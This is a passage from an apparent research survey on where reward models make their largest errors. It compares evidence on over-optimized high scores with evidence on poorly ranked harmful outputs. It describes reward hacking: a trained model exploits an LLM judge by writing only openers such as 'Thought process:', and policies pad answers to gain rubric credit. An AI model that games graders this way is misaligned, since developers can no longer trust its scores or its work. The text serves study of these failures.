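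Ordinary measurement noise can't explain the fall. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores one point higher is half a point better on average. The top responses are overrated, but choosing a higher score never lowers the expected quality. Quality can fall only if the errors have a different distribution or depend on the kind of response. Gao and colleagues think most of the fall comes from responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

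The experiment uses a large reward model in place of people, which is a weakness because that model shares an architecture with the small ones, and nothing in the set-up captures the difference between a label and what a person wants. The curves also plot averages for increasingly optimized systems rather than sorting one system's responses by score, so they show only indirectly that the highest-scoring responses are the bad ones.

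Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, came closer to showing where on the score scale the errors occur. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, by reinforcement learning against a reward model with a pairwise accuracy of about 70%. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained model's responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning. The reward model's scores rose throughout training, but the trained model's win rate eventually fell. After one pass through the training prompts, it won 0.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of user instructions.

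Fu and colleagues also converted the scores into predicted win rates by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each response's lead over the starting model's response to the same prompt. The predictions tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, but the relationship weakened above that. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, so the scores became unreliable well before they looked extreme.

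This is some of the most direct evidence for the top-of-range view, but it has a confounder. Scores rise during training, so high scores tend to come from heavily trained models. The break at 0.8 could occur for high scores in general, or only for the unusual text that a model produces after long training against one reward model. In the second case, a high score for an untrained model's response might still be trustworthy.

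Changing the reward helps a little to distinguish these explanations. When Fu and colleagues capped the reward used in training, the final assigned score was lower and the win rate was higher. Their preferred method uses the predicted win rate as the reward. This reward flattens as it approaches 1, so the model gains little from extreme scores. A model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 71% on AlpacaEval. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average didn't help, perhaps because the limit rose with the scores.

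Some of the benefit comes from more stable training and is unrelated to exploits. The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), relies on a second network that predicts future rewards, and very large rewards make that network unstable. In several runs, the assigned score eventually crashed along with the win rate. A model that had found an exploit would have kept its high score, so these crashes look like training failures.

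The results with GRPO are easier to interpret because GRPO has no second network. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the assigned score kept rising. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the win rate rose to about 84%, and the two measures never diverged for long. Over-optimization is common in these experiments but not inevitable, even when the model trains directly on the raw score.

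### Which poor answers reach the top

Like the false account of the Electoral College, the high-scoring failures in Fu and colleagues' runs are confident and on topic. One user asked for an introductory slide about computer chips in aerospace and defence. The trained model replied with a stream of technical and space-related words, including "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". Another user wanted to compare the prices of a Caribbean holiday and a trip to Las Vegas. The reply praised the beaches, snorkelling and spas at length but never compared the two.

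These examples were selected, but mathematics problems allow a more systematic look because every answer is either right or wrong. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) sampled many responses to each of 500 secondary-school competition problems and found the highest-scoring wrong response to each. They then counted how many samples gave the same final answer as that response. For most problems, fewer than five did. Common wrong answers were rarely the ones with the highest score.

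Li and colleagues think that rare answers are unfamiliar to the reward model. It learned from pairs of correct and incorrect responses that cover only a small part of what a language model can produce, and drawing more samples brings in more responses from outside that part. Three other results fit this account:

- As the number of samples grew, the reward model's choice switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one more and more often. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, made fewer such switches.
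- More random sampling lowered the accuracy of best-of-N, while the accuracy of majority voting stayed steady except at the most random settings.
- Best-of-N with 32 samples did worse than majority voting on easy problems and better on hard ones. On an easy problem nearly every sample is right, so the majority is safe and a single overrated oddity can only do harm.

Some of the pattern would appear even if the scores were random. If 28 of 32 samples are correct, any wrong answer is rare, and if the wrong samples are spread over twenty different answers, the highest-scoring one will usually be rare too. The count would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the count for a random scorer.

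Li and colleagues compared ordinary best-of-N with weighted best-of-N, which adds up the scores of all responses that reach the same final answer. If isolated, overrated answers cause most of the errors, weighting should help a great deal, because the total for a popular answer could exceed a single high score. Across two language models, two reward models and three sets of problems, it changed accuracy by between −2 and +6 percentage points. Li and colleagues' own method, which combines pooled scores with tighter control over sampling, gained more, including a rise from 61% to 76% in one of the competition-problem tests. Rare wrong answers are probably a real source of error at the top of the range, but these results don't suggest they are the main one.

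### Exploits of judges and rubric graders

Many developers now have a language model judge responses instead of training a separate network to score them. In the simplest version, the judge is given the question, the correct answer and the response, and decides whether the response is correct. Even with the correct answer, such a judge can accept responses that don't attempt the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model being trained stopped solving problems and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text). It wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, consistently marked as correct.

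Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten replies that contained no answer. Four were each a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the other six were openers in several languages. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these replies on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average over the ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
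| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |

A yes-or-no judge has only two scores, so it makes its largest possible error whenever it accepts a poor output. Acceptance rates varied by task, and o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on a different set of questions. A larger judge was not always safer, as the results for the two Qwen models show. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

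The flaw was also easy to fix. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The two judges trained on this mixture accepted almost none of the ten replies on most of the tests, even though none of those replies were among the fragments. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary responses.

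These acceptance rates don't measure how many top-scoring responses are bad in ordinary use, because a language model that hasn't trained against such a judge almost never answers a mathematics problem with only a colon. The experiment does show that the exploits exist, and the failed training run shows that reinforcement learning can find them.

Rubrics may still be open to reward hacking, even though a response has to satisfy a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) checking the criteria. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, independently checked the same criteria but did not influence training.

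Overly generous scores alone don't prove that training exploits the grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias raises the grader's scores by the same amount throughout training, but can't make true quality fall while the assigned score rises. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the same idea by treating the assigned score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Exploitation occurs when training raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. The evidence for it therefore comes more from how the assigned score and true quality change during training than from the gap between them at any one time.

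With the weak grader, the assigned score rose steeply, while the score from the three reference models rose much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, and measured the share that all three reference models rejected:

| Grader and subject | Newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected |
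|---|---|
| Weak grader, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak grader, science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong grader, medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong grader, science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise may come from how this share is calculated. Once a model stops improving, it receives few new credits that it deserves, so mistaken credits make up a larger share of the new ones even if the grader errs no more often. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, provides a useful check. The model trained with the weak grader peaked on it at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end of training.

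In 36% of the grading mistakes, the grader gave credit for a criterion when the response met only some parts of it. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response had left unstated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic instead of the specific claim. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. Training increased the number of these errors but did not introduce new kinds.

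A stronger grader does not solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three reference models as judges to compare the medical model trained with the strong grader to the model it started from. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

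In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. A model could therefore raise its score by adding material, true or not. The judges may have objected partly to length, since conciseness fell most, but length can't have been their only objection because the number of incorrect claims also rose during training.

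Developers have begun to address these weaknesses. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on a fixed target. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training.

### Top-scored answers in ordinary pools

Most of this evidence comes from models trained against a score or from tests designed to fool a judge. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether top scores also go wrong among ordinary responses. It uses a public dataset with about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, exam questions from many subjects, short Python programs and precise instructions. Each prompt has 32 responses from four language models released in 2024, and each response is labelled correct or incorrect. Thirteen reward models scored every response,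 giving 65 combinations of reward model and task.

Their main measure, the *tail excess*, is the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt, minus the share among all 32, averaged over the prompts. If half of the responses to a prompt are correct and three of the top four are, the difference for that prompt is +25 percentage points. A negative excess means that the highest-scoring responses are correct less often than responses picked at random. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it.

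The excess was positive in 59 of the 65 combinations. All six negative results came from the programming task. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points the share of correct programs falls when best-of-N uses all 32 candidates instead of whichever smaller number gives the highest share.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Loss at N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
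| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |

A best N of 1 means that a developer would do better to pick a program at random than to use the reward model. Gui and colleagues chose a limit on N using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The limit had a statistically significant benefit for InternLM2-7B, Starling, Nemotron and Eurus, but the benefit for the other two models could have been due to chance.

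These results are evidence against a strong form of the top-of-range view, which holds that the highest scores usually go to poor outputs. They also suggest that the six failures were not specific to the top. All six reward models had ranking accuracy close to or below chance. They could not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones anywhere in the range, so their poor top choices are unsurprising.

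Gui and colleagues tested this by comparing how well different measures predict where a limit on N would help. They scored each measure by the chance that it rates a case where the limit clearly helped as riskier than one where it didn't. The tail excess scored 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972, a difference well within the margin of error. The limit clearly helped in only nine of the 130 cases, so any finer comparison is difficult. For these reward models, a developer who had checked only ranking accuracy would have had nearly the same warning.

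The failures also depended on which language model had written the programs. Eurus had an excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models also did well on programs by some language models and badly on programs by others. A "bad top" therefore depends on both the reward model and the language model it scores, so a safe result with one language model may not carry over to another.

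The incorrect programs with top scores look like mild exploits of the reward model. Compared with other incorrect programs, they were about 13% longer and more likely to run without a syntax error, define the requested function, describe it in a comment and come with an explanation. This is consistent with the model scoring programs on polish more than correctness. But the comparison is only descriptive, and a program with valid syntax is usually more likely to be correct than one without.

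To check the measure, Gui and colleagues included a crude scorer based on length. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, so the measure can detect poor answers at the top of the score range outside programming. In a separate test with larger pools, they had four reward models score 256 answers by Qwen2.5-7B to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 grade-school problems. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically supported fall in accuracy as N grew to 256.

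A reward model can make large errors at the top of its range even when the tail excess is positive. If 50% of all responses are correct and 60% of the top four are, the excess is +10 points, but 40% of the top four are still wrong. Averaging over four responses can also hide a single exploit in first place. When Gui and colleagues narrowed the measure to the top two, the excess turned negative for a seventh combination, this one on the science questions.

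The size of the pools also limits the audit. With 32 responses per prompt, a flaw that affects one response in a thousand hardly changes the results, but a search over thousands of responses would usually select a response with that flaw. Gui and colleagues prove that no pool of a fixed size can rule out a later decline. Their 13 reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or may face more persuasive wrong answers. All five tasks have answers that a program can check, so the audit provides little evidence about advice, explanation or creative writing, where several of the worst exploits occurred.

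Finally, no language model in the audit had trained against the reward model that scored it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the reference models on 83% of criteria when checking the starting model's responses. An audit at that point would have found a mediocre but usable grader and missed the later stage of training, when most of the new credits were wrong.

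## The case for the bottom of the range: harmful and poor outputs

Bad outputs can vary far more in quality than good ones do. A vague answer about removing a wasp nest wastes the reader's time, while one that recommends a lighter could burn the house down. A reward model that scores the two about the same has made a very large error, even if both scores are low. People who think reward models are worst at the bottom of the range usually blame the training data, which contains plenty of evidence about which outputs are good but much less about how bad the others are.

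### Disasters that the data never show

The same worry arose earlier in robotics, where researchers infer a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. Suppose that the reward for a robot's route depends on the terrain it crosses:

$$R = w_{\text{path}}\,n_{\text{path}} + w_{\text{grass}}\,n_{\text{grass}} + w_{\text{lava}}\,n_{\text{lava}}$$

Each $n$ is the number of squares of one terrain on a route, and each $w$ is the reward for crossing one such square. If every demonstration takes place somewhere without lava, $n_{\text{lava}}$ is zero for every route the demonstrator took or could have taken. The demonstrations can show that grass is worse than path, but a lava weight of −1,000 fits them exactly as well as a weight of +5, and more demonstrations in the same place don't change this.

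*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes a related point about rewards that engineers write by hand. In its example, an engineer tests a reward on paths and grass, sees the robot behave well, then sends it to a place with lava, which the engineer never considered. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive straight across the lava. The paper's method has the robot treat the written reward as evidence only about the places the engineer had in mind. The robot then keeps a range of possible values for lava, plans for the worst of them and drives around it.

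Comparisons between responses are more informative than demonstrations because every pair has a loser, but they can also leave the order of bad responses undetermined. Suppose raters compare a rude reply and a dangerous reply only with good replies, never with each other, and always prefer the good ones. Training lowers the scores of both bad replies, but the data doesn't determine which should be lower. Once each score is a few points below that of the good reply, lowering it further barely changes the loss. The reward model can put the dangerous reply below the rude one only if it generalises from comparisons between other bad replies.

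Those comparisons can become scarce as assistants improve. The 2022 project that trained a helpful and harmless assistant collected about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. About 42,000 came from its earliest assistant, and the rest came from best-of-N sampling. The project later gathered comparisons from assistants trained with reinforcement learning to improve accuracy at high scores, but none of these covered harmlessness. The reward model therefore kept learning about good answers from newer assistants, but learned about harm almost entirely from an older assistant's misbehavior.

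### Every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied how ten openly available reward models score bad answers as well as good ones. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. The vocabularies held about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, and the models had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine of the ten were among the top twenty on the original RewardBench in January 2025.

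In all ten score distributions, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. Words such as "love" and "freedom" scored highest. The lowest-scoring tokens varied more between models. One reward model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while another from the same developer gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

Christian and colleagues also matched the scores to standard word lists that rate how positive or negative a word is. In eight of the ten reward models, scores differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. The scores of positive words were also more spread out.

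The comparison with people used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices among roughly 7,500 items. The reward models scored each of these items as an answer to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. Kendall's tau measures agreement as the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column gives the equivalent pairwise accuracy, ignoring ties.

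| Items | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.29 | about 65% |
| The 100 that people ranked highest | 0.19 | about 60% |
| The 100 that people ranked lowest | 0.08 | 54% |

Among the items people liked least, the reward models' ranking was barely better than guessing. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models ranked it much higher.

The reward models also made large errors in the other direction, scoring harmless terms too low. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, but its average rank among the reward models was 6,591st. "Human sexual activity" was 45th for people and 5,913th for the reward models. Christian and colleagues suspect that these errors are a side effect of harmlessness training. If references to a group appear mostly in rejected responses, a reward model can learn to score the reference itself low. Other researchers had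 already found this fault in hate-speech detectors.

A search for longer answers supports that explanation. Christian and colleagues repeatedly swapped tokens in answers to push one reward model's score as low as possible. The word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest thing" question and "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" A reward model that scored the word low only because it was too negative for the first question should have scored it high on the second. When the answers were longer still, the lowest-scoring ones were strings of broken code.

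Christian and colleagues trace the weak sensitivity at the low end to the question that raters answer. Developers usually ask which response is better and seldom which is worse. Psychologists have found that such wording can matter. People asked which of two holidays they would prefer look for attractive features, while people asked which they would cancel look for drawbacks, so a holiday with many of both can be chosen in either case. Similarly, asking raters for the better response might draw their attention to strengths, and a reward model trained on their choices would then learn to distinguish strengths finely but faults only roughly.

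### How much the word rankings can bear

When Christian and colleagues asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words received the higher scores, and on average the reward models distinguished more finely among negative words than among positive ones, though only five of the ten models showed this reversal. This fits poorly with the explanation that years of "which is better?" had made reward models insensitive to negative things. The long tail of high scores remained, which suggests a simpler explanation, that reward models separate fitting answers more finely than unfitting ones, whatever the subject. If so, the experiment is evidence about poor answers but provides little evidence about harmful ones.

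The proposed cause has other difficulties. A rater who picks the better of two responses has also identified the worse one, so asking for the worse one instead would matter only if it changed what the rater notices. Christian and colleagues did not test this by training reward models on both kinds of question. Developers also don't always ask for the better response. In the 2022 project, the crowdworkers who tested for harm chose the *more harmful* reply.

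The bunching of low scores may be correct. A vocabulary is largely word fragments, punctuation and pieces of code, nearly all equally useless as names for the greatest thing ever. A perfect scorer would give most of these tokens about the same low score and produce a long tail of high scores for the rest.

The human comparison avoids that problem, but its figures are imprecise. For two unrelated rankings of 100 items, tau varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a tau of 0.08 is hard to distinguish from zero. For a single reward model, the difference between 0.19 and 0.08 would be only slightly larger than its standard error. Averaging over ten reward models reduces the uncertainty less than averaging ten independent results would, because the models rank the items fairly similarly and are all compared with the same human ranking.

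That human ranking could be unreliable at the bottom. Items had 479 comparisons on average, but "Evolution" had 3,195 and "Penile injury" had six. If the lowest-ranked items had few comparisons, their order would be mostly noise, and no reward model could match it well.

The website's use of Elo ratings makes this unlikely. In Elo, a system from chess, each result changes a player's rating by a limited amount. With a common setting, a loss to an equally rated opponent lowers the rating by 16 points. An item that starts at the average and loses all six of its comparisons to average opponents would fall by less than 100 points. Items with few votes should therefore stay near the middle of the ranking, because reaching the bottom takes many losses. This is an inference from how Elo works, since Christian and colleagues give the overall spread of votes but not the number for each part of the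 ranking.

Even items with many votes may have no clear order. Visitors could agree that a genocide and a famine are both terrible but divide evenly over which is worse. Splitting the votes randomly in half and comparing the two resulting rankings would show how much agreement was possible at each end of the range. Without that comparison, a low tau could reflect disagreement among people as easily as errors by reward models.

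The larger limitation is that the items averaged about two words. Reward models learn from whole replies to requests, so a bare noun phrase is an unusual input for them, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over. "The Holocaust" is also a terrible answer to their question, but it isn't harmful in the way that instructions for a crime are, so evidence about harm has to come from responses that could hurt someone.

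### Bad against worse

Detecting a harmful response and judging how harmful it is are separate skills. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) measures both. Its reward model takes a written safety policy and the conversation as input and scores whether the latest reply complies, so a film studio and a language school can use the same model with different rules.

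To test severity, they had a language model list the subtypes of a category of harm, such as violence, from most to least severe. They then wrote stricter and more lenient policies by banning more or fewer of the subtypes. The model being tested scored the same conversation under a strict policy and a lenient one, and was correct if it rated the reply as safer under the lenient one. They ran this test on conversations from two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix. In a third test, which used the Safe-RLHF dataset, the task was to identify the safer of two real responses.

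The table compares these results with ordinary detection of unsafe replies. Detection scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged replies that are unsafe with the share of unsafe replies that the model flags, and have a maximum of 1. The other columns are pairwise accuracies.

| Model | Detection, BeaverTails | Severity, BeaverTails | Detection, WildGuardMix | Severity, WildGuardMix | Safer of two responses |
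|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.84 | 65% | 0.95 | 53% | 59% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.80 | 64% | 0.95 | 58% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.76 | 61% | 0.91 | 60% | 64% |
| Jiang and colleagues' model | 0.91 | 78% | 0.95 | 65% | 76% |

On WildGuardMix, the safety classifiers LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma flagged unsafe text about as well as the new reward model, but their severity judgments were close to chance. Much of this comes from their training, in which a crude joke and a plan for a massacre get the same "unsafe" label. A classifier trained this way learns to separate safe replies from unsafe ones but learns very little about how harmful an unsafe reply is. Jiang and colleagues add that such classifiers tend to output probabilities close to zero or one, which leaves little room to express degrees of harm.

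The severity tests probably exaggerate the weakness. When the researchers checked 100 pairs of policies by hand, the intended order of strictness was right in 85, so some answers counted as errors may be correct. A reply can also break both policies equally, leaving no real difference to detect. The Safe-RLHF test doesn't have these problems, and the three baselines still reached only 59% to 64% on it.

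However, the baselines were two classifiers and a chat model, not ordinary reward models trained on preferences. Ordinary reward models might order harms better, since their training data can include comparisons between a bad response and a worse one. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) trained reward models on two safety datasets and measured accuracy on 512 held-out pairs from each. Accuracy was 63% and 69%, not far from the classifiers' results on Safe-RLHF.

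People may not do much better on such pairs. The first of Pathmanathan and Huang's datasets comes from the 2022 project, whose researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of a sample of comparisons. Some of the difficulty at the bottom of the range therefore comes from the human judgements rather than the reward model.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that missing training data explains another part of the error. A model trained without the strict and lenient policy pairs chose the safer of two real responses 66% of the time. Adding those pairs raised this to 77% but hardly changed detection on WildGuardMix. An eight-billion-parameter model could evidently learn much about severity once its training data covered it.

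### Plainly harmful responses score low

Reward models do very well on standard safety tests, which is the best argument against the view that their largest errors fall at the bottom of the range. The leading models that Malik and colleagues list score between 88% and 97% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, but only between 35% and 66% on precise instruction following.

Four of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues studied are on that list:

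| Reward model | Safety | Staying on the question | Factuality | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.8% | 95.4% | 78.5% | 70.0% | 37.2% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B v0.2 | 96.9% | 91.7% | 76.7% | 67.2% | 37.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 94.2% | 93.2% | 73.7% | 70.5% | 40.3% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 91.8% | 97.6% | 68.8% | 63.9% | 45.0% |

These reward models may have trouble ranking unpleasant nouns, but they nearly always score the acceptable response to a dangerous request above three unacceptable ones. They make errors far more often when a response breaks a precise instruction or contains a mathematical mistake. These figures are good evidence that reward models can recognise harm.

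The test is easier than its name suggests, though. Each item compares one response that declines the request with three that comply. A reward model that gave a high score to anything resembling a refusal would pass nearly every item without assessing the content of the other three responses or ranking them by severity. Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided areas where users disagree about what a model should do, which makes the correct answers more trustworthy but leaves out borderline cases.

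An older result doesn't depend on a refusal being among the choices. The 2022 project tested its reward model on *Bot Adversarial Dialogues*, a public set of a few thousand conversations between people and chatbots, with each chatbot reply labeled as harmful or not. The reward model gave the harmful replies significantly lower scores. The chatbots were quite different from the assistants in its training data, so it had learned something about harm that carried over to unfamiliar text.

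A reward model can give harmful replies lower scores on average and still miss many of them. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless replies both follow a normal distribution and their averages are one standard deviation apart. A randomly chosen harmful reply then outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 24% of the time. With a few thousand replies, a much smaller difference would be statistically significant. The replies also came from different conversations, so each score may include an arbitrary offset for its prompt, which adds noise to the comparison. Comparing pairs of replies within one conversation would reduce this noise.

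### Harm without the usual signs

A request for help with a crime gives a reward model strong evidence about which replies will be bad, but much real harm comes from replies to innocent requests. The false account of the Electoral College that misled the 2022 reward models had no warning signs in its subject or tone. Neither did the friendly advice to burn out a wasp nest in the invented example. To score such answers low, a reward model has to detect that their content is wrong or dangerous.

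Subject and tone can also make a harmless exchange look dangerous. XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether models refuse too much, include safe requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. Jiang and colleagues had several models judge a reply that simply agreed to each request. Their own reward model had an F1 of 0.94 on XSTest and 0.83 on OR-Bench. The four others scored 0.83 to 0.92 on XSTest but only 0.47 to 0.78 on OR-Bench. Of those four, a 20-billion-parameter safety model scored highest on XSTest and lowest on OR-Bench.

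Unfamiliar rules cause even larger drops. DynaBench tests models on a wide range of safety policies that people wrote to be logically demanding. LlamaGuard's F1 falls from 0.95 on WildGuardMix, which covers familiar harms, to 0.13 on DynaBench, and ShieldGemma's falls from 0.95 to 0.38. The general chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does no better than either on WildGuardMix but gets 0.73 on DynaBench. The two classifiers were trained mainly on fixed lists of harms, so these results reflect the limits of their training more than those of safety models in general. They still show that near-perfect detection of familiar harms doesn't predict how well a model will handle a kind of harm its developers left out.

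Ordinary reward models need a different test, because they don't take a policy as input. Pathmanathan and Huang searched for responses that their reward models scored wrongly. They used each reward model's scores to steer a language model's word choices towards either harmful responses with high scores or harmless responses with low scores. They then had two stronger language models check whether each response was harmful or harmless.

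The search found both missed harms and false alarms, but it succeeded less often with missed harms. This difference depended partly on a setting that limited the search to the five most likely tokens at each step to keep the text readable, so it may not mean that false alarms are more common. Allowing more tokens produced more missed harms but made the text harder to read. Simpler methods that reworded responses without using the reward model also found missed harms, but they mostly failed to find false alarms. An ordinary user could therefore come across a high-scoring harmful response more easily than the search results suggest.

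One of their published examples shows how a comparison between two bad responses can mislead. A user asks for help with a financial crime, and both responses in the dataset go along with it. One of them had to be the preferred response, so training raised its score. The reward model gave it 3.3 and the other 2.1. A refusal that the search produced scored −1.2, though it was badly garbled, which may explain some of the low score. Still, the dataset's comparison for that request could only teach the reward model which response was less bad, not whether either was acceptable or whether a refusal would have been better.

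Pathmanathan and Huang then added the wrongly scored responses to the training data with the correct preferences, which increased the number of pairs by about 10%. On average, the retrained reward models were more robust to changes in a response's wording that kept its meaning, though they were slightly less robust to one of the four kinds of change. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by between half a point and two points.

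Some of the harmful responses in such a search also count as exploits, so both camps can cite them. The bottom-of-range view also covers harmful responses with middling scores, which best-of-N would rarely select and a search for high scores would miss. Among the tests described here, comparisons of one bad response with a worse one come closest to measuring that error. The safety benchmarks, with their single refusal, hardly measure it.

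## Whether small quality gaps and missing data explain both patterns

A third position holds that reward models make mistakes when two responses are close in quality or when the training data contained little like them, not because the responses score high or low. Both conditions can occur anywhere in the score range. A good assistant writes many strong answers that barely differ, so close pairs are common at the top. Crowdworkers who ask an assistant for everyday help see few dangerous replies, so their comparisons provide little data at the bottom. With a different assistant or dataset, close pairs could be common at the bottom and data scarce at the top.

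### How closeness alone lowers accuracy

Suppose that each score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores then has an error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. If the better response leads by a quality gap $g$, the reward model orders the pair correctly with probability

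$$P(\text{correct order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Quality gap | Correct order | Wrong order | Average quality lost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58% | 42% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 76% | 24% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.01 |

The scores are equally noisy in every row, but this reward model would seem barely better than a coin toss if tested only on pairs 0.3 apart, and reliable if tested only on pairs two apart. The last column multiplies the gap by the chance of a wrong order, which gives the average quality lost per pair. The closest pairs produce the most mistakes, but the average loss is largest for pairs about one unit apart.

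Razin and colleagues allow for this by defining accuracy relative to a chosen distribution of response pairs. They warn that benchmark pairs may differ considerably from those a reward model scores in training.

The same arithmetic explains much of the best-known result at the top of the range. Bai and colleagues' reward model ordered 74% of pairs correctly for their plain assistant and 70% for best-of-N. If quality and score error vary equally from one response to the next, the expected accuracy on random pairs is 75%. Picking the best of 16 responses by such a score makes typical quality gaps about 20% smaller. A new reward model with errors of the original size would order about 72% of these pairs correctly. This rough calculation gives a drop of about 3 points, most of the observed 4, without assuming that strong responses are harder to score.

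### Comparing top and bottom at equal gaps

To separate the effect of high scores from the effect of small gaps, a researcher has to compare pairs at the top of the range with pairs at the bottom that are equally far apart. The gap has to be measured by something other than the reward model under test, on a scale where a point means the same at both ends. One way is to match pairs by how strongly people agree on which response is better. If 80% of judges prefer the better response both in a pair of strong responses and in a pair of weak ones, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both pairs the same gap.

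None of the studies behind the two earlier positions makes this comparison:

- Bai and colleagues raised a threshold on the assigned score and acknowledged that the remaining pairs would have similar scores.
- Zhang and colleagues took their strong and weak pairs from two different language models, did not match the gaps and counted ties as errors. The weaker model may well have produced more uneven responses, which would have made its pairs easier.
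- Christian and colleagues compared the 100 items that people ranked highest with the 100 they ranked lowest. The website's Elo ratings estimate how far apart items are, but the researchers converted them to ranks, which discards the distances. Under the normal-error model, closeness alone would explain the weaker agreement at the bottom if the typical gap there were about 60% smaller than at the top.

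Viswanathan and colleagues came closest to testing this explanation. Their specificity measure uses pairs of answers that they treat as equally good or equally bad, so the quality gap in every pair is zero. But they pooled the results for correct and wrong answers. Separate figures would have shown whether a reward model's scores differ more between equally good answers or between equally bad ones.

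### Errors by the size of the gap

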